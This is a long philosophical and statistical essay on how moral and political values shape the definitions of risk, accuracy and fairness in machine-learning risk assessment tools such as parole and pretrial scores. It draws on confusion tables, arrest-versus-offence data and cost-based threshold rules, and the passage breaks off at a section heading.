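# Values in the Concepts of Fairness, Accuracy and Risk in Machine-Learning Risk Assessment

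## What would it mean for a risk tool's concepts to carry values?

A risk assessment tool is a statistical procedure that estimates how likely a person is to have an outcome such as committing another crime, defaulting on a loan or falling seriously ill. Courts, banks, hospitals and child-welfare agencies consult these estimates before deciding what to do about the person. American criminal justice has used risk assessment since at least the 1930s. For decades, according to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, it relied on the judgement of psychologists, social workers and probation officers. Later tools replaced the experts' judgement with a statistical model, and by the end of the 2010s nearly every state used risk assessment in some form. Many newer tools use machine learning, in which a computer fits the model to records of past cases.

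People judge risk tools by whether they are accurate and fair. Before a computer can use "accurate", "fair" or "risk", someone has to turn the word into a formula, and usually more than one formula is available. The public is split over whether moral and political values go into that choice. In a 2018 Pew survey, which the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson cites in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), 40 per cent of respondents thought that programs can make decisions free of human bias, and 58 per cent thought that programs will always reflect it. Specialists disagree too, partly because they interpret the question differently.

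### One person, from record to decision

Suppose a parole board is considering the case of a 24-year-old man who is in prison for burglary and has two earlier arrests. A prison social worker enters his age, his criminal history and his answers to a questionnaire about work, schooling and family into a risk tool. The tool weights each item and combines the results into a risk score, which is meant to express the probability of a stated outcome.

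The weights come from training. The developer assembles records of people who left prison years ago and picks one recorded event, the target outcome, for the tool to predict. In many tools, this is rearrest within two years. A learning algorithm then searches for the weights that best predict that outcome from the ages, arrests and other items in the records. The result is the trained model, which scores the man. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, complains with some justification that philosophers use "algorithm" for both the learning procedure and its product, so it is not always clear which one they are calling value-laden.

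Suppose the model gives the man a score of 0.45, meaning it predicts that about 45 in 100 people with records like his will be rearrested within two years. The agency has set a threshold above which a person counts as high risk. If that threshold is 0.4, the board sees "high risk" beside his name when it decides whether to release him.

Labels of this kind are easy to misread. The federal courts' pretrial tool sorts defendants into five levels. The Appeal reports that fewer than 20 per cent of people at level five incur a new charge while on release, but a judge might well suppose that the figure is 80 per cent or more.

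A risk score is separate from the decision it informs. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that a prediction by itself changes nothing for the person assessed, and that fairness or unfairness arises only with the rule for using it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) likewise divides an algorithmic decision into estimated probabilities and ethical norms about how much error to accept. On this view, it is natural to look for values at the end of the process, where someone acts on the score.

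People make many choices before any score exists. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) catalogue these choices in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. Someone has to decide what the system is for (less crime, fewer people in jail, higher profits for a bank), whom it covers and what options the decision-maker has. In their pretrial example, a judge chooses between release, bail and detention. Those options leave out text-message reminders of court dates, money for transport and help with child care. A fairness formula can be used to check whether a court spreads detention evenly across groups, but not whether detention was an acceptable option in the first place.

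The data do not determine what a risk tool should predict, though this is easy to overlook. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, health care and employment. A child-welfare screener wants to know how likely harm is if the agency does not intervene. But the records include many families the agency helped, so a model that simply predicts recorded outcomes will rate as safe some children who were safe only because of that help. Without guidance in the prompt, none of the six models in the first round corrected for this in the child-welfare or health-care code. Five newer models did so in 23 per cent of their child-welfare answers and 2 per cent of their health-care answers. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, the rate reached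 99 to 100 per cent. These results concern the models' competence rather than their morals, but the same records supported two different estimates, and only the tool's purpose could determine which one to compute.

### Counting the errors

Comparing a tool's labels with what happened shows how well it works. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) do this in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* with a cross-tabulation that machine-learning researchers call a confusion table. Here is one for an invented group of 100 people on parole, with the threshold at 0.4.

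| | High risk | Low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rearrest within two years** | 30 true positives | 10 false negatives | 40 |
| **No rearrest** | 18 false positives | 42 true negatives | 60 |
| **Total** | 48 | 52 | 100 |

"Positive" does not mean good. It marks the event that prompted the assessment, here a rearrest, much as a positive medical test marks disease.

The base rate is the share of the group for whom the target outcome occurs, here 40 out of 100, or 40 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of rearrested people whom the tool had classed as low risk, 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of people *not* rearrested whom the tool had classed as high risk, 18 out of 60, or 30 per cent. The positive predictive value is the share of people classed as high risk who were rearrested, 30 out of 48, or 62.5 per cent.

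In one passage, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as false positives divided by everyone *predicted* to have the trait, which here would be 18 out of 48, or 37.5 per cent. But that quantity is one minus the positive predictive value, which Berk and colleagues call the failure prediction error. The false positive rate is false positives divided by everyone who does not have the trait. A parolee who is going to stay out of trouble might ask how likely people like him are to be labelled high-risk anyway, and the answer is 30 per cent. A board member looking at a high-risk label might ask how often such labels turn out wrong, and the answer is 37.5 per cent. The public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American courts use, was largely about which of these questions fairness concerns.

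If the threshold is raised to 0.5, the tool might class 26 people as high risk, of whom 20 are rearrested and 6 are not. The false positive rate then falls from 30 to 10 per cent, the false negative rate doubles to 50 per cent, and the positive predictive value rises to about 77 per cent. Total errors fall slightly, from 28 to 26. The label changes for 22 people, including the man who scored 0.45. Of these 22, 12 will not be rearrested and 10 will. Counting errors can settle whether sparing the 12 is worth missing the 10, but only for someone who already thinks that both kinds of error are equally bad.

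### The value-free ideal

Philosophers of science debated this sort of choice long before it arose in machine learning. Scientists, too, go beyond their data, and they need standards for choosing between conclusions that fit the same observations. The usual list of standards comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Critics had accused him of making the choice between theories a matter of mob psychology, and Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, answered with five criteria that he thought scientists share. A good theory is accurate, meaning that its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations. It is consistent, both with itself and with accepted theories in neighbouring fields. It has broad scope, extending well beyond the facts it was built to explain. It is simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look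 unconnected. It is also fruitful, leading to new findings.

Later writers called such criteria epistemic values, because they seem to serve truth. Non-epistemic values are everything else one might care about, such as justice, public safety, profit and personal loyalty. Under the value-free ideal, only epistemic values should guide inference from evidence. An engineer who followed this ideal would pick the model that best predicts new cases, and might prefer simpler models, but would not consider who gets hurt when the model is wrong.

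The value-free ideal covers less of science than its name suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* divides research into choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis and using the results. Hardly anyone denies that interests and morals affect the first and last stages, so the argument is about the two in between. The entry also distinguishes the ideal, which is a recommendation, from the value-neutrality thesis, which claims that scientists *can* gather evidence and assess theories without judgements based on interests or morals. If the thesis is false, nobody can fully meet the ideal, though one might still try to come close. Johnson reports the philosopher Heather Douglas's suggestion that a more accurate name would be the "epistemic-values-only-in-scientific-inference ideal".

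Kuhn's list is a less secure foundation than this use of it suggests, because Kuhn himself stressed that the criteria are imprecise and often conflict. Even accuracy alone may not settle which theory is better. In eighteenth-century chemistry, the oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in reactions, but only the older phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. To choose between them on accuracy, a chemist had to decide where accuracy mattered more. The same problem arises in choosing between two risk tools when one predicts violent rearrests well and minor ones badly, and the other does the reverse.

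Some philosophers dislike the vocabulary for a different reason. Norton argues in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* that calling these criteria "values" makes them sound freely chosen, as if two people could disagree about them without either being mistaken. The objection has force, because if accuracy and mercy are both just "values", it becomes too easy to conclude that every choice is political. We have to use the distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic reasons before we can show that it fails.

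Brown writes in *For Values in Science* that specialists are now close to agreeing that the value-free ideal is untenable, although defences of it keep appearing. Exactly what they agree on is less clear, because "value-laden" has several meanings.

### What "value-laden" can mean

Ward (2021), in *On "Value-Laden" Science*, distinguishes four ways values can bear on a choice: they can cause it, be affected by it, motivate it, or justify it. Sterkenburg applies this distinction to machine learning, and sensibly adds that the choices belong to engineers. Calling an algorithm value-laden is then a claim about how people came to design it, or about what could justify the design.

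Values can cause a choice without the chooser thinking about them. In an example from Ward's later *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, a thrifty mother lists the ten cheapest dogs at a shelter and her son picks the cutest. Her thrift helped determine which dog came home, but he never thought about money. Choices also affect things that people value, whether or not anyone intends it. If a town builds pickleball courts and the residents quarrel over line calls, the decision has damaged the community's cohesion.

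A risk tool is obviously value-laden in these two causal senses. Somebody paid for the parole tool because they cared about crime, prison budgets, or fairness to prisoners, so values helped cause every later design choice. And since a wrong score can keep a man in prison, choices about the score affect his liberty. Ward calls the claim about effects "basically tautological" for any choice whose errors have practical consequences. The details can still deserve a great deal of study, such as who funded a particular tool and who was harmed by its mistakes. But the bare claim that values are somewhere in the causal chain is also true of bridges and bus timetables, and a defender of the value-free ideal can accept it without changing their position.

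The dispute is about the reasons for a choice, and the reason that motivates a choice can differ from the reason that justifies it. Sterkenburg repeats Ward's example of a politician who owns a nursing-home company and votes for better health benefits for the elderly. His motivating reason is money, but the need to repair gaps in health care may still justify the vote.

Suppose a developer leaves the threshold at 0.5 because that is the software's default. If the man's lawyer asks why 0.5 is the *right* threshold for parole, she can't justify it by saying it was the default. She could reply that 0.5 gives the fewest errors when the scores are sound probabilities. The lawyer will then ask why a parole board should want the fewest errors, when one kind of error keeps a harmless man in prison and the other releases a future offender. Any good answer will weigh those harms against each other.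 Justifying her choice therefore depends on non-epistemic values, even though none motivated it.

Some defenders of the value-free ideal say that a scientist whose evidence leaves several options open could always choose among them at random, for example by tossing a coin, so values are never required. Ward shows that this argument answers some claims about the role of values but not others. A random choice of threshold would still affect the 22 people between 0.4 and 0.5, but the developer would not need a moral motive for preferring one number to the other. Nor would the developer need a moral defence of the number, though only because they would no longer be defending it at all. Critics add that the decision to toss a coin also needs a reason, and that this reason will be practical. Ward rightly replies that they need a further argument to show that a choice inherits the values behind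 the procedure that produced it.

The interesting claim about "risk", "accuracy" and "fairness" is that whoever chooses a formula for them cannot adequately defend the choice on epistemic grounds alone. This claim could be true of one formula and false of another, and it could be true even of a developer with no political opinions. On another view, some of these words are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate, whichever formula is chosen.

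### Data, engineers and principle

Johnson also distinguishes three questions that people on both sides tend to confuse: whether the data reflect human values, whether engineers in fact bring values to their designs, and whether a value-free tool is possible in principle.

She thinks there is little to discuss about the data. Records of human behaviour contain the social patterns that produced them, including injustices. Better measurement would help only up to a point. Mitchell and colleagues imagine that we could record every crime perfectly. The figures would then be free of statistical bias but would still depend on what a society has decided to call a crime.

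Whether engineers bring values into risk tools is an empirical question. Johnson mentions commercial pressure, but there are more creditable cases. Mitchell and colleagues describe a pretrial tool whose updated version, for the sake of fairness, ignores missed court dates once enough time has passed. Similarly, American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years. An old bankruptcy may well help to predict default, but the rule reflects a view about how long a person should have to answer for it.

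Neither sort of evidence settles Johnson's question, which is whether a value-free tool is possible in principle. She asks whether even a superhuman engineer, immune to self-interest and worldly pressure, could build one that works on real data and affects real people. Nobody doubts that one can invent a harmless algorithm for fictitious numbers. Because the value-free ideal is a claim about what is possible, examples of biased data sets and greedy companies do not refute it. The question also matters in practice, because if values entered only through bad records or bad incentives, better records and incentives would remove them.

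Johnson argues that they would not. One of her reasons is inductive risk, the chance of error in accepting a conclusion that the evidence does not guarantee. The 22 people between the two thresholds are a small example. Even if the engineer had flawless records and no employer, the choice between 0.4 and 0.5 would be just as open. A defender of the ideal can reply that the engineer need not make that choice and can just give the parole board the number 0.45.

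## What does a tool measure when it reports risk?

If the parole board receives only the number 0.45, it still needs to know which outcome has that probability and why that probability counts as a risk.

The word has several technical meanings. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, separates five and illustrates them all with smoking:

1. An unwanted event that may or may not occur. Lung cancer is one of the risks that smokers face.
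2. The cause of such an event. Smoking is itself a health risk.
3. The probability of such an event. The risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life may be as high as 50 per cent.
4. The expectation value of such an event, meaning its probability multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be. The total risk from smoking exceeds that from any other cause that risk analysts have studied.
5. The fact that someone decides with known probabilities. Decision theorists call this a decision "under risk".

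A recidivism score, which estimates how likely someone is to return to crime, is a risk in the third sense, the probability of an unwanted event. Professional risk analysts mostly use the fourth, probability multiplied by severity, which entered their field with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk*. Suppose two men up for parole both score 0.45, but one is likely to be arrested for shoplifting and the other for armed robbery. Their risks are equal in the third sense but very different in the fourth. To calculate the fourth, someone has to decide how many shopliftings are as bad as one robbery. Accident analysts often measure severity by counting deaths, and a different measure would give a different risk. *Philosophical issues related to risks and values* (2018) infers from the standard definition that risk already entangles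 facts with values.

A developer who reports only a probability still makes a judgment about severity. A tool that predicts "any rearrest" treats shoplifting and robbery as the same event, so it uses a severity scale with only two levels, rearrest and no rearrest.

### Unwanted by whom?

Hansson's first four senses of risk all involve an unwanted event. A developer could use the parole records to estimate the man's chance of finding a job, but nobody would call the result his risk of employment. The definitions do not specify whose wishes count. This hardly matters for lung cancer, but it does for rearrest. The man doesn't want to be rearrested, and neither does an agency that counts rearrests as failures want it to happen. A neighbour whose house he has burgled didn't want the burglary, but she does want him arrested as soon as possible. For the public, then, rearrest is mostly a sign of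 the unwanted event. Legislators decide which conduct counts as an offence.

Möller (2009) argues in *Thick Concepts in Practice* that the concept of risk itself involves evaluation, as well as the choice of event. He classes risk as a thick concept, one that seems to describe and evaluate at once, as cruelty does. He holds that risk can't be reduced to probability and harm, even if both are described in neutral terms.

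Möller draws on G. E. Moore's open question argument. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether a pleasant thing is good would be pointless, like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Yet it seems to be a real question. Likewise, someone who knows the probability and size of the harm from each of two activities can still sensibly ask which is riskier. Möller names three considerations that keep this question open.

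Epistemic uncertainty concerns how far we can trust our own estimate. A score of 0.45 based on 20,000 similar cases is more trustworthy than the same score based on 40. In an example from Hansson, he checks a revolver, finds it empty and says he knows it is unloaded. Someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. He refuses, which seems reasonable even though only the stakes have changed.

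Möller's "distributive normativity" concerns who bears the harm. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, one option exposes a single person to a 0.9 probability of death, and the other exposes each of 100 people to a probability of 0.01. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 for the first option and 1 for the second, so the first carries less risk in Hansson's fourth sense. Many people would still refuse to expose one person to so much danger.

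His third consideration, "border normativity", concerns what belongs in the assessment. A parole tool's developer has to decide, for instance, whether to count an arrest if prosecutors later drop the charges.

The older account of thick concepts, which R. M. Hare defended, treats them as neutral descriptions with an evaluation attached. "Cruel" would mean something like "deliberately causes suffering", plus disapproval. Risk would likewise be the probability of an event, which a statistician can estimate, plus the judgement that the event is bad, which anyone may make. A defender can treat the case of the 100 people the same way, by saying that the first option is less risky and also less fair.

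Möller replies that the descriptive and evaluative aspects make sense only as a whole. The usual argument for this is that a neutral description does not tell us how to apply the word to new cases. For example, a dentist may deliberately cause suffering without being cruel, and such exceptions look random to anyone who doesn't see what is wrong with cruelty. The argument works quite well for "danger to the public", since a neutral description doesn't settle whether a fist fight between brothers counts. It works badly for "arrest within two years", which a clerk with no moral opinions could apply to every case.

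Even if Möller is right, claims about risk need not be matters of opinion. A bridge, for example, can be unsafe even if its users think it is safe. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the European research project Phil-RISK also classed risk and safety as thick concepts, and concluded that the evaluative aspects of these concepts do not threaten their objective aspects.

### Defining the problem away

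A developer can also avoid the debate by stipulating that "risk" means the probability of an arrest that appears in the state's records within two years of release. Physicists define "work" in this way. They say that a porter who stands still with a heavy suitcase does no work on it, which doesn't contradict the everyday view that the porter is working, because physicists use the word in a technical sense.

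Under this stipulation, whether 0.45 is a sound estimate of the probability of E does not depend on whether E is bad or whether anyone minds it. Möller's argument concerns the ordinary concept of risk, so it does not apply to the technical term.

But a parole board may read "risk" in its ordinary sense. One test is to replace "risk: 0.45" on the man's file with "probability of a recorted arrest within two years: 0.45". If the board would treat him the same way, the word made no difference. If it would be more lenient, the ordinary meaning was influencing its decision despite the developer's definition. The longer wording is better and has no drawback.

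Stipulating that risk means the probability of an event E also gives no reason to choose one event over another. The probability that the man will move house is as well defined as the probability that he will be arrested. Developers choose arrest because someone wants to prevent the conduct that arrest is supposed to indicate. So the choice of E matters more for risk tools than it first appears, and the debate about thick concepts matters less.

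### Three scores for one man

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) reports that American courts commonly use tools that predict a missed court date, a rearrest within a fixed period, or a rearrest for a violent offence. The documentation for COMPAS defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Misdemeanours are minor offences, so under this definition an arrest for petty theft counts as much as an arrest for murder.

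The example below shows how much the definition matters. It gives the outcomes after release for 1,000 invented people whose records resemble the 24-year-old burglar's. (How closely a record must resemble his is a separate problem.)

| Definition of E | People for whom E occurs | His score |
|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest within two years | 450 | 0.45 |
| Any new conviction within two years | 270 | 0.27 |
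| Rearrest for a violent offence within six months | 30 | 0.03 |

The same man gets different scores, each correct for its own definition. Suppose 110 of the 1,000 are arrested for a violent offence within two years. Then counting only violent offences lowers his score from 0.45 to 0.11, and shortening the period lowers it further, to 0.03. At the agency's threshold of 0.4, he is high risk only under the first definition, though an agency that changed the definition would presumably change the threshold too.

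These are three different quantities, not three scales for the same one. A woman with a long record of arrests for drug possession might score 0.60 for any rearrest within two years and 0.01 for a violent rearrest within six months. She is then a greater risk than the man if risk means any rearrest, but he is three times the risk she is if it means a violent one. Adjusting the threshold cannot remove this disagreement, because the two definitions rank the two people in opposite orders.

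Some considerations for choosing E are purely epistemic. Violent rearrests within six months are rare, so a developer needs many more records to estimate their probability well. A two-year period gives more events to learn from, but the records will be older when the tool comes into use. A parole board can't decide which question to ask just by working out which ones the data can answer. If it mainly wants to prevent injuries, it has reason to prefer a rough estimate of the risk of violence to a precise estimate of the risk of any arrest.

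The choice among offence, arrest and conviction is harder. Zilka and colleagues picture the justice system as a funnel. Many offences never come to the attention of the police. Those that do may lead to an arrest, a fine or an informal warning, and only some arrests lead to convictions. A developer who uses convictions excludes many people who did nothing wrong, but also guilty people whose cases collapsed. Using arrests includes more guilty people, but also more innocent ones. The public cares about offences, but no complete record of them exists. The terms are also easy to confuse. The Offender Group Reconviction Scale, a British tool, is named for reconviction, yet *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists it as a tool for predicting rearrest.

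Someone also has to choose the date from which risk is measured. Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues (2022), in *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction*, propose that employers' background checks should use a person's risk on the day of the check, not on the day of their last contact with the justice system. If a man has spent eight years out of prison without an arrest, a score from his release date leaves out that evidence.

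### Measuring what nobody can observe

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) apply these social science methods to risk tools. They use "construct" for the thing one wants to measure, and "operationalization" for the observable stand-in together with the assumptions that link it to the construct. Socioeconomic status is a construct, and income is a common but crude way to operationalize it, because it gives too low a status to a wealthy artist who earns little. Risk of recidivism is also a construct, and COMPAS operationalizes it through arrests.

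Construct validity is how well the measurements capture the construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is always a matter of degree, and they divide it into seven aspects. Face validity, the easiest to satisfy, requires only that the numbers look plausible, as COMPAS scores probably do. Content validity requires the operationalization to cover the whole construct and nothing else. COMPAS does worse here because its definition of recidivism includes false arrests and omits crimes that lead to no arrest.

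Convergent validity is agreement with other, established measures of the same construct. Such agreement could easily mislead a court, because if two companies both train their tools on arrests, their scores will tend to agree, and this is no evidence that either tool measures offending.

Discriminant validity requires that a measure not track something other than what it is meant to measure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) turns this into a statistical test, using COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida. The test compares how well a model predicts rearrest with how well it predicts that the defendant is under 25. A model that predicted youth at least as well as rearrest would be hard to defend as a measure of recidivism. The paper runs the same comparison with race, and acknowledges that using rearrest as the legitimate target is "itself debatable".

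Jacobs and Wallach use a medical example from Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues to show what can happen when these checks come late. American health systems used a tool that predicted the cost of patients' care to find those who most needed extra care. But cost depends on access to care as well as on health. Only 18 per cent of the patients the tool selected were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in how ill they were. The researchers could show this because they had separate data on the patients' health, but comparable data on crime are much harder to find.

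The most controversial aspect of validity is consequential validity, an idea from the psychologist Samuel Messick. It makes the social effects of using a measurement part of its validity, so the assessor has to ask "What world do we wish to live in?" Anyone who accepts this has accepted that the validity of a risk score depends on moral values. A defender of the value-free ideal should reject it, and can do so without much difficulty, because a thermometer may be accurate even if a tyrant uses it to harm people. The other aspects of validity don't depend on Messick's idea. Content validity alone requires a decision about what the construct includes, and people who agree on every fact about shoplifting may disagree about whether it belongs in "risk to the public".

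### How well does arrest track offending?

Evidence on violent crime complicates a common criticism of risk tools, that arrest data exaggerate offending by Black people. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) calculated how often violent incidents led to an arrest, using about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Every incident involved one victim and one offender, each listed as Black or White.

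| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Murder** | 73% | 67% |
| **Rape** | 27% | 25% |
| **Robbery** | 36% | 19% |
| **Aggravated assault** | 62% | 44% |
| **Simple assault** | 57% | 43% |
| **All five** | 56% | 42% |

White offenders were more likely to be arrested than Black offenders, and the gap was widest for aggravated assault and robbery. Much of the gap comes from geography. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 per cent led to an arrest, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 per cent of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and 5 per cent of those with White offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the state's arrest rate for Black offenders.

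Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true. Police may put less effort into investigating crimes against Black victims, which are usually committed by Black offenders. Residents with long experience of police misconduct may also be less willing to help an investigation. If the first explanation is right, the low arrest rate is itself an injustice to those victims.

These findings cover only incidents that the police knew about. In a national survey for 2019, victims said that about two in five violent incidents had been reported. About half of the incidents in the 16-state data led to an arrest, so a rough guess is that police make an arrest in one in five of all violent incidents. When the researchers used regression to control for the circumstances of the crime, the association between race and arrest changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on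 which incidents they included. A tool trained on Tennessee's arrests would probably underestimate reoffending by people like those in Memphis. A tool that predicted any violent arrest would similarly underestimate the danger from rapists, because so few rapes lead to an arrest.

Drug crimes and drunk driving show the opposite pattern. The police usually discover these offences through patrols and stops, and have more freedom to decide whom to arrest. Using a national survey in which people reported their own offences and arrests, Zilka and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic men who said they had used drugs, sold drugs or driven drunk were more likely than White men to have been arrested for it.

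They then estimated how this affects risk scores. If the police catch one group more often, equal arrest records do not imply equal offending. The number of offences equals the number of arrests divided by the arrest rate, so ten arrests imply 500 offences at a rate of 2 per cent but 250 at 4 per cent. Yet developers often defend a tool as racially neutral on the ground that it gives the same score to two people of the same age and sex with the same arrest record.

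Zilka and colleagues took arrest records from Harris County, Texas, and used national surveys to estimate how many offences had gone unrecorded. They distributed these simulated offences among the people in the records and calculated scores on four existing tools. When they compared Black and White people of similar age, sex and arrest history, Black people scored higher by 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's range. When they compared people with similar offending, part recorded and part simulated, the gap was 4.5% to 11%. It rose from 1.1% to 7.1% on one widely used scale, which predicts any new arrest, and from 0.9% to 4.7% on the companion scale, which predicts violent arrests.

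The size of these figures is uncertain, because national arrest rates may not fit one Texan county and no public data show how unrecorded offences are spread among people with different records. The Black–White gap persisted under many changes to the assumptions, but the Hispanic–White gap barely changed in the main simulation and was unstable in others. The Black–White gap also grew, which was likely once the researchers had put higher arrest rates for Black people's drug offences into the simulation.

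More data about a person can make this problem worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences, because each offence was more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the person is also less likely to offend in future, but still more likely to be arrested. A model that includes neighbourhood will therefore predict arrests better and offences worse. They prove more generally that a developer should leave out information that, given everything else in the model, is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

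To apply the rule, the developer has to know how neighbourhood relates to offending, and arrest records cannot show this. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore had to simulate offences under a range of assumptions when they analysed 25,918 real felony cases. Surveys of victims and offenders provide some evidence of who commits crimes, though it is imperfect, so Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) slightly overstate the problem in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* when they say that reliable figures exist only on who gets arrested. In victims' reports, the racial make-up of violent offenders roughly matches the arrest figures. But Fogliato and colleagues point out that similar averages don't imply that every offender has the same chance of arrest.

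How closely arrests track offending is a factual question, and better surveys could reduce the uncertainty. But the answer differs by type of crime, so a developer has to make a moral choice about which arrests to include in E. Including drug arrests brings in the offences for which the bias against Black defendants is best documented, but if the developer leaves them out, the tool won't measure the risk of conduct that the legislature has made a crime.

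### The harm that detention does

Every target so far concerns something the defendant might do. A judge who detains a man before trial also exposes him to harm. He may lose his job or his home, and another prisoner may attack him. These are unwanted events that may or may not occur, so they are risks in Hansson's first sense, and a developer with the right records could estimate their probability. The common pretrial targets leave them out. Prisons do use tools to forecast violence among inmates, but Zilka and colleagues describe these as measuring the threat that prisoners pose to staff and to one another, so they too assess the prisoner as a source of danger. One can object that a court which sees only such scores gets an estimate of the harm that release might do, but not of the harm that detention might do.

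One could defend a tool that measures only the defendant's risk to others by saying that courts have the job of protecting the public. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues write that an American judge's decision after an arrest often depends on the defendant's estimated risk to public safety. On this view, leaving out the harm that detention does to the defendant doesn't make the tool defective, just as a smoke alarm isn't defective for failing to estimate water damage from the sprinklers. The judge can still hear about the defendant's job and children from his lawyer.

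This reply answers the charge that the tool is inaccurate, but it is less convincing as a defence of the score sheet. The judge has to decide whether to detain the man, not merely whether he is dangerous, and a probability given to two decimal places may well influence the judge more than a lawyer's plea. The reply also depends on a view about what courts are for. A developer who relies on it has a respectable reason for choosing E, but that reason comes from law and political morality and could not have come from arrest records.

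## What makes a risk prediction accurate?

Suppose a state has perfect records of violent offences and has decided that its tool should predict those committed within two years of release. Of 1,000 people due for release, 100 will commit one. Tool A flags nobody as high risk, so it is wrong about the 100 and right about the other 900. Its accuracy, the share of people it classifies correctly, is 90 per cent. Tool B flags 200 people, 70 of whom offend. It wrongly flags the other 130 and misses 30 offenders, so its accuracy is 84 per cent.

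Tool A predicts no violence in every case, so its accuracy would be even higher if violence were rarer. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, point out that a rule that always predicts a negative is 99 per cent accurate when 1 per cent of cases are positive. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, calls such a model useless because it finds none of the cases it was built to find.

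Whether Tool A is worse than Tool B depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Let a false flag count as 1 unit of harm and a missed offender as k units, where k cannot be determined from the 1,000 records. Tool A's errors then add up to 100k units and Tool B's to 130 + 30k, so Tool B does less harm when k is above about 1.86. Someone who thinks missing a violent offender is twice as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless person should choose Tool B, while someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad should choose Tool A, even if it is a rubber stamp.

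### From error costs to a threshold

The same reasoning works for one person. Let p be the probability that he will offend. If the board flags him, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive. If it doesn't flag him, the expected cost is p × the cost of a false negative. Flagging is better when

p × cost of a false negative > (1 − p) × cost of a false positive,

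and rearranging this gives the threshold rule:

**flag when p > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).**

Here the cost of an error means how much worse the error is than the correct decision about the same person. A correct decision can also do harm, since detaining a man who would have offended still takes away his liberty. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives a version of the rule with a separate value for each of the four possible outcomes.

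The table applies the rule to three harm ratios and adds up the harm done by the two tools, counting the less harmful error as 1 unit.

| Cost of a false positive to cost of a false negative | Threshold | Harm from Tool A | Harm from Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 to 1** | 0.91 | 100 | 1,330 |
| **1 to 1** | 0.50 | 100 | 160 |
| **1 to 4** | 0.20 | 400 | 250 |

The first ratio matches William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The last might suit an agency that mainly fears violence by the people it releases. The burglar who scored 0.45 for any rearrest would count as high risk only at the ratio of 1 to 4.

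The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out how bad one kind of error must be relative to the other to justify a given threshold. The agency in the burglar's case set its threshold at 0.4, which is right if failing to flag someone who will be rearrested is one and a half times as bad as flagging someone who won't be.

The rule also gives Tool B's break-even point. Of the people Tool B flags, 35 per cent offend, so flagging the whole group is worthwhile only for someone whose threshold is below 0.35, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 1 to 1.86.

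The rule is limited because it assumes that p is right and that every false positive does the same amount of harm. Detention may do much more damage to a man with a job and small children than to a man with neither, and a single threshold doesn't account for the difference.

### Accuracy as a cost assumption

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic treatment of these costs in machine learning. It argues that researchers should judge a classifier by the consequences of the decisions people make with it, and shows that several standard measures are averages of the same quantity.

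To define that quantity, scale the two costs so that they add up to 1. A false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c. By the threshold rule, c is then also the best threshold. The expected cost per person is

c × (share of people who are false positives) + (1 − c) × (share of people who are false negatives).

If both errors cost the same, c is 0.5, and the expected cost is half the share of people classed wrongly. It follows that

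accuracy = 1 − 2 × expected cost at c = 0.5.

Tool A's expected cost is 0.05 and Tool B's is 0.08, which correspond to accuracies of 90 and 84 per cent. Flores and colleagues credit this identity to work published in 2012, but object to its moral implications. An agency that picks a sentencing tool for its accuracy treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, which most legal and ethical traditions reject.

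### Scoring the probability instead of the label

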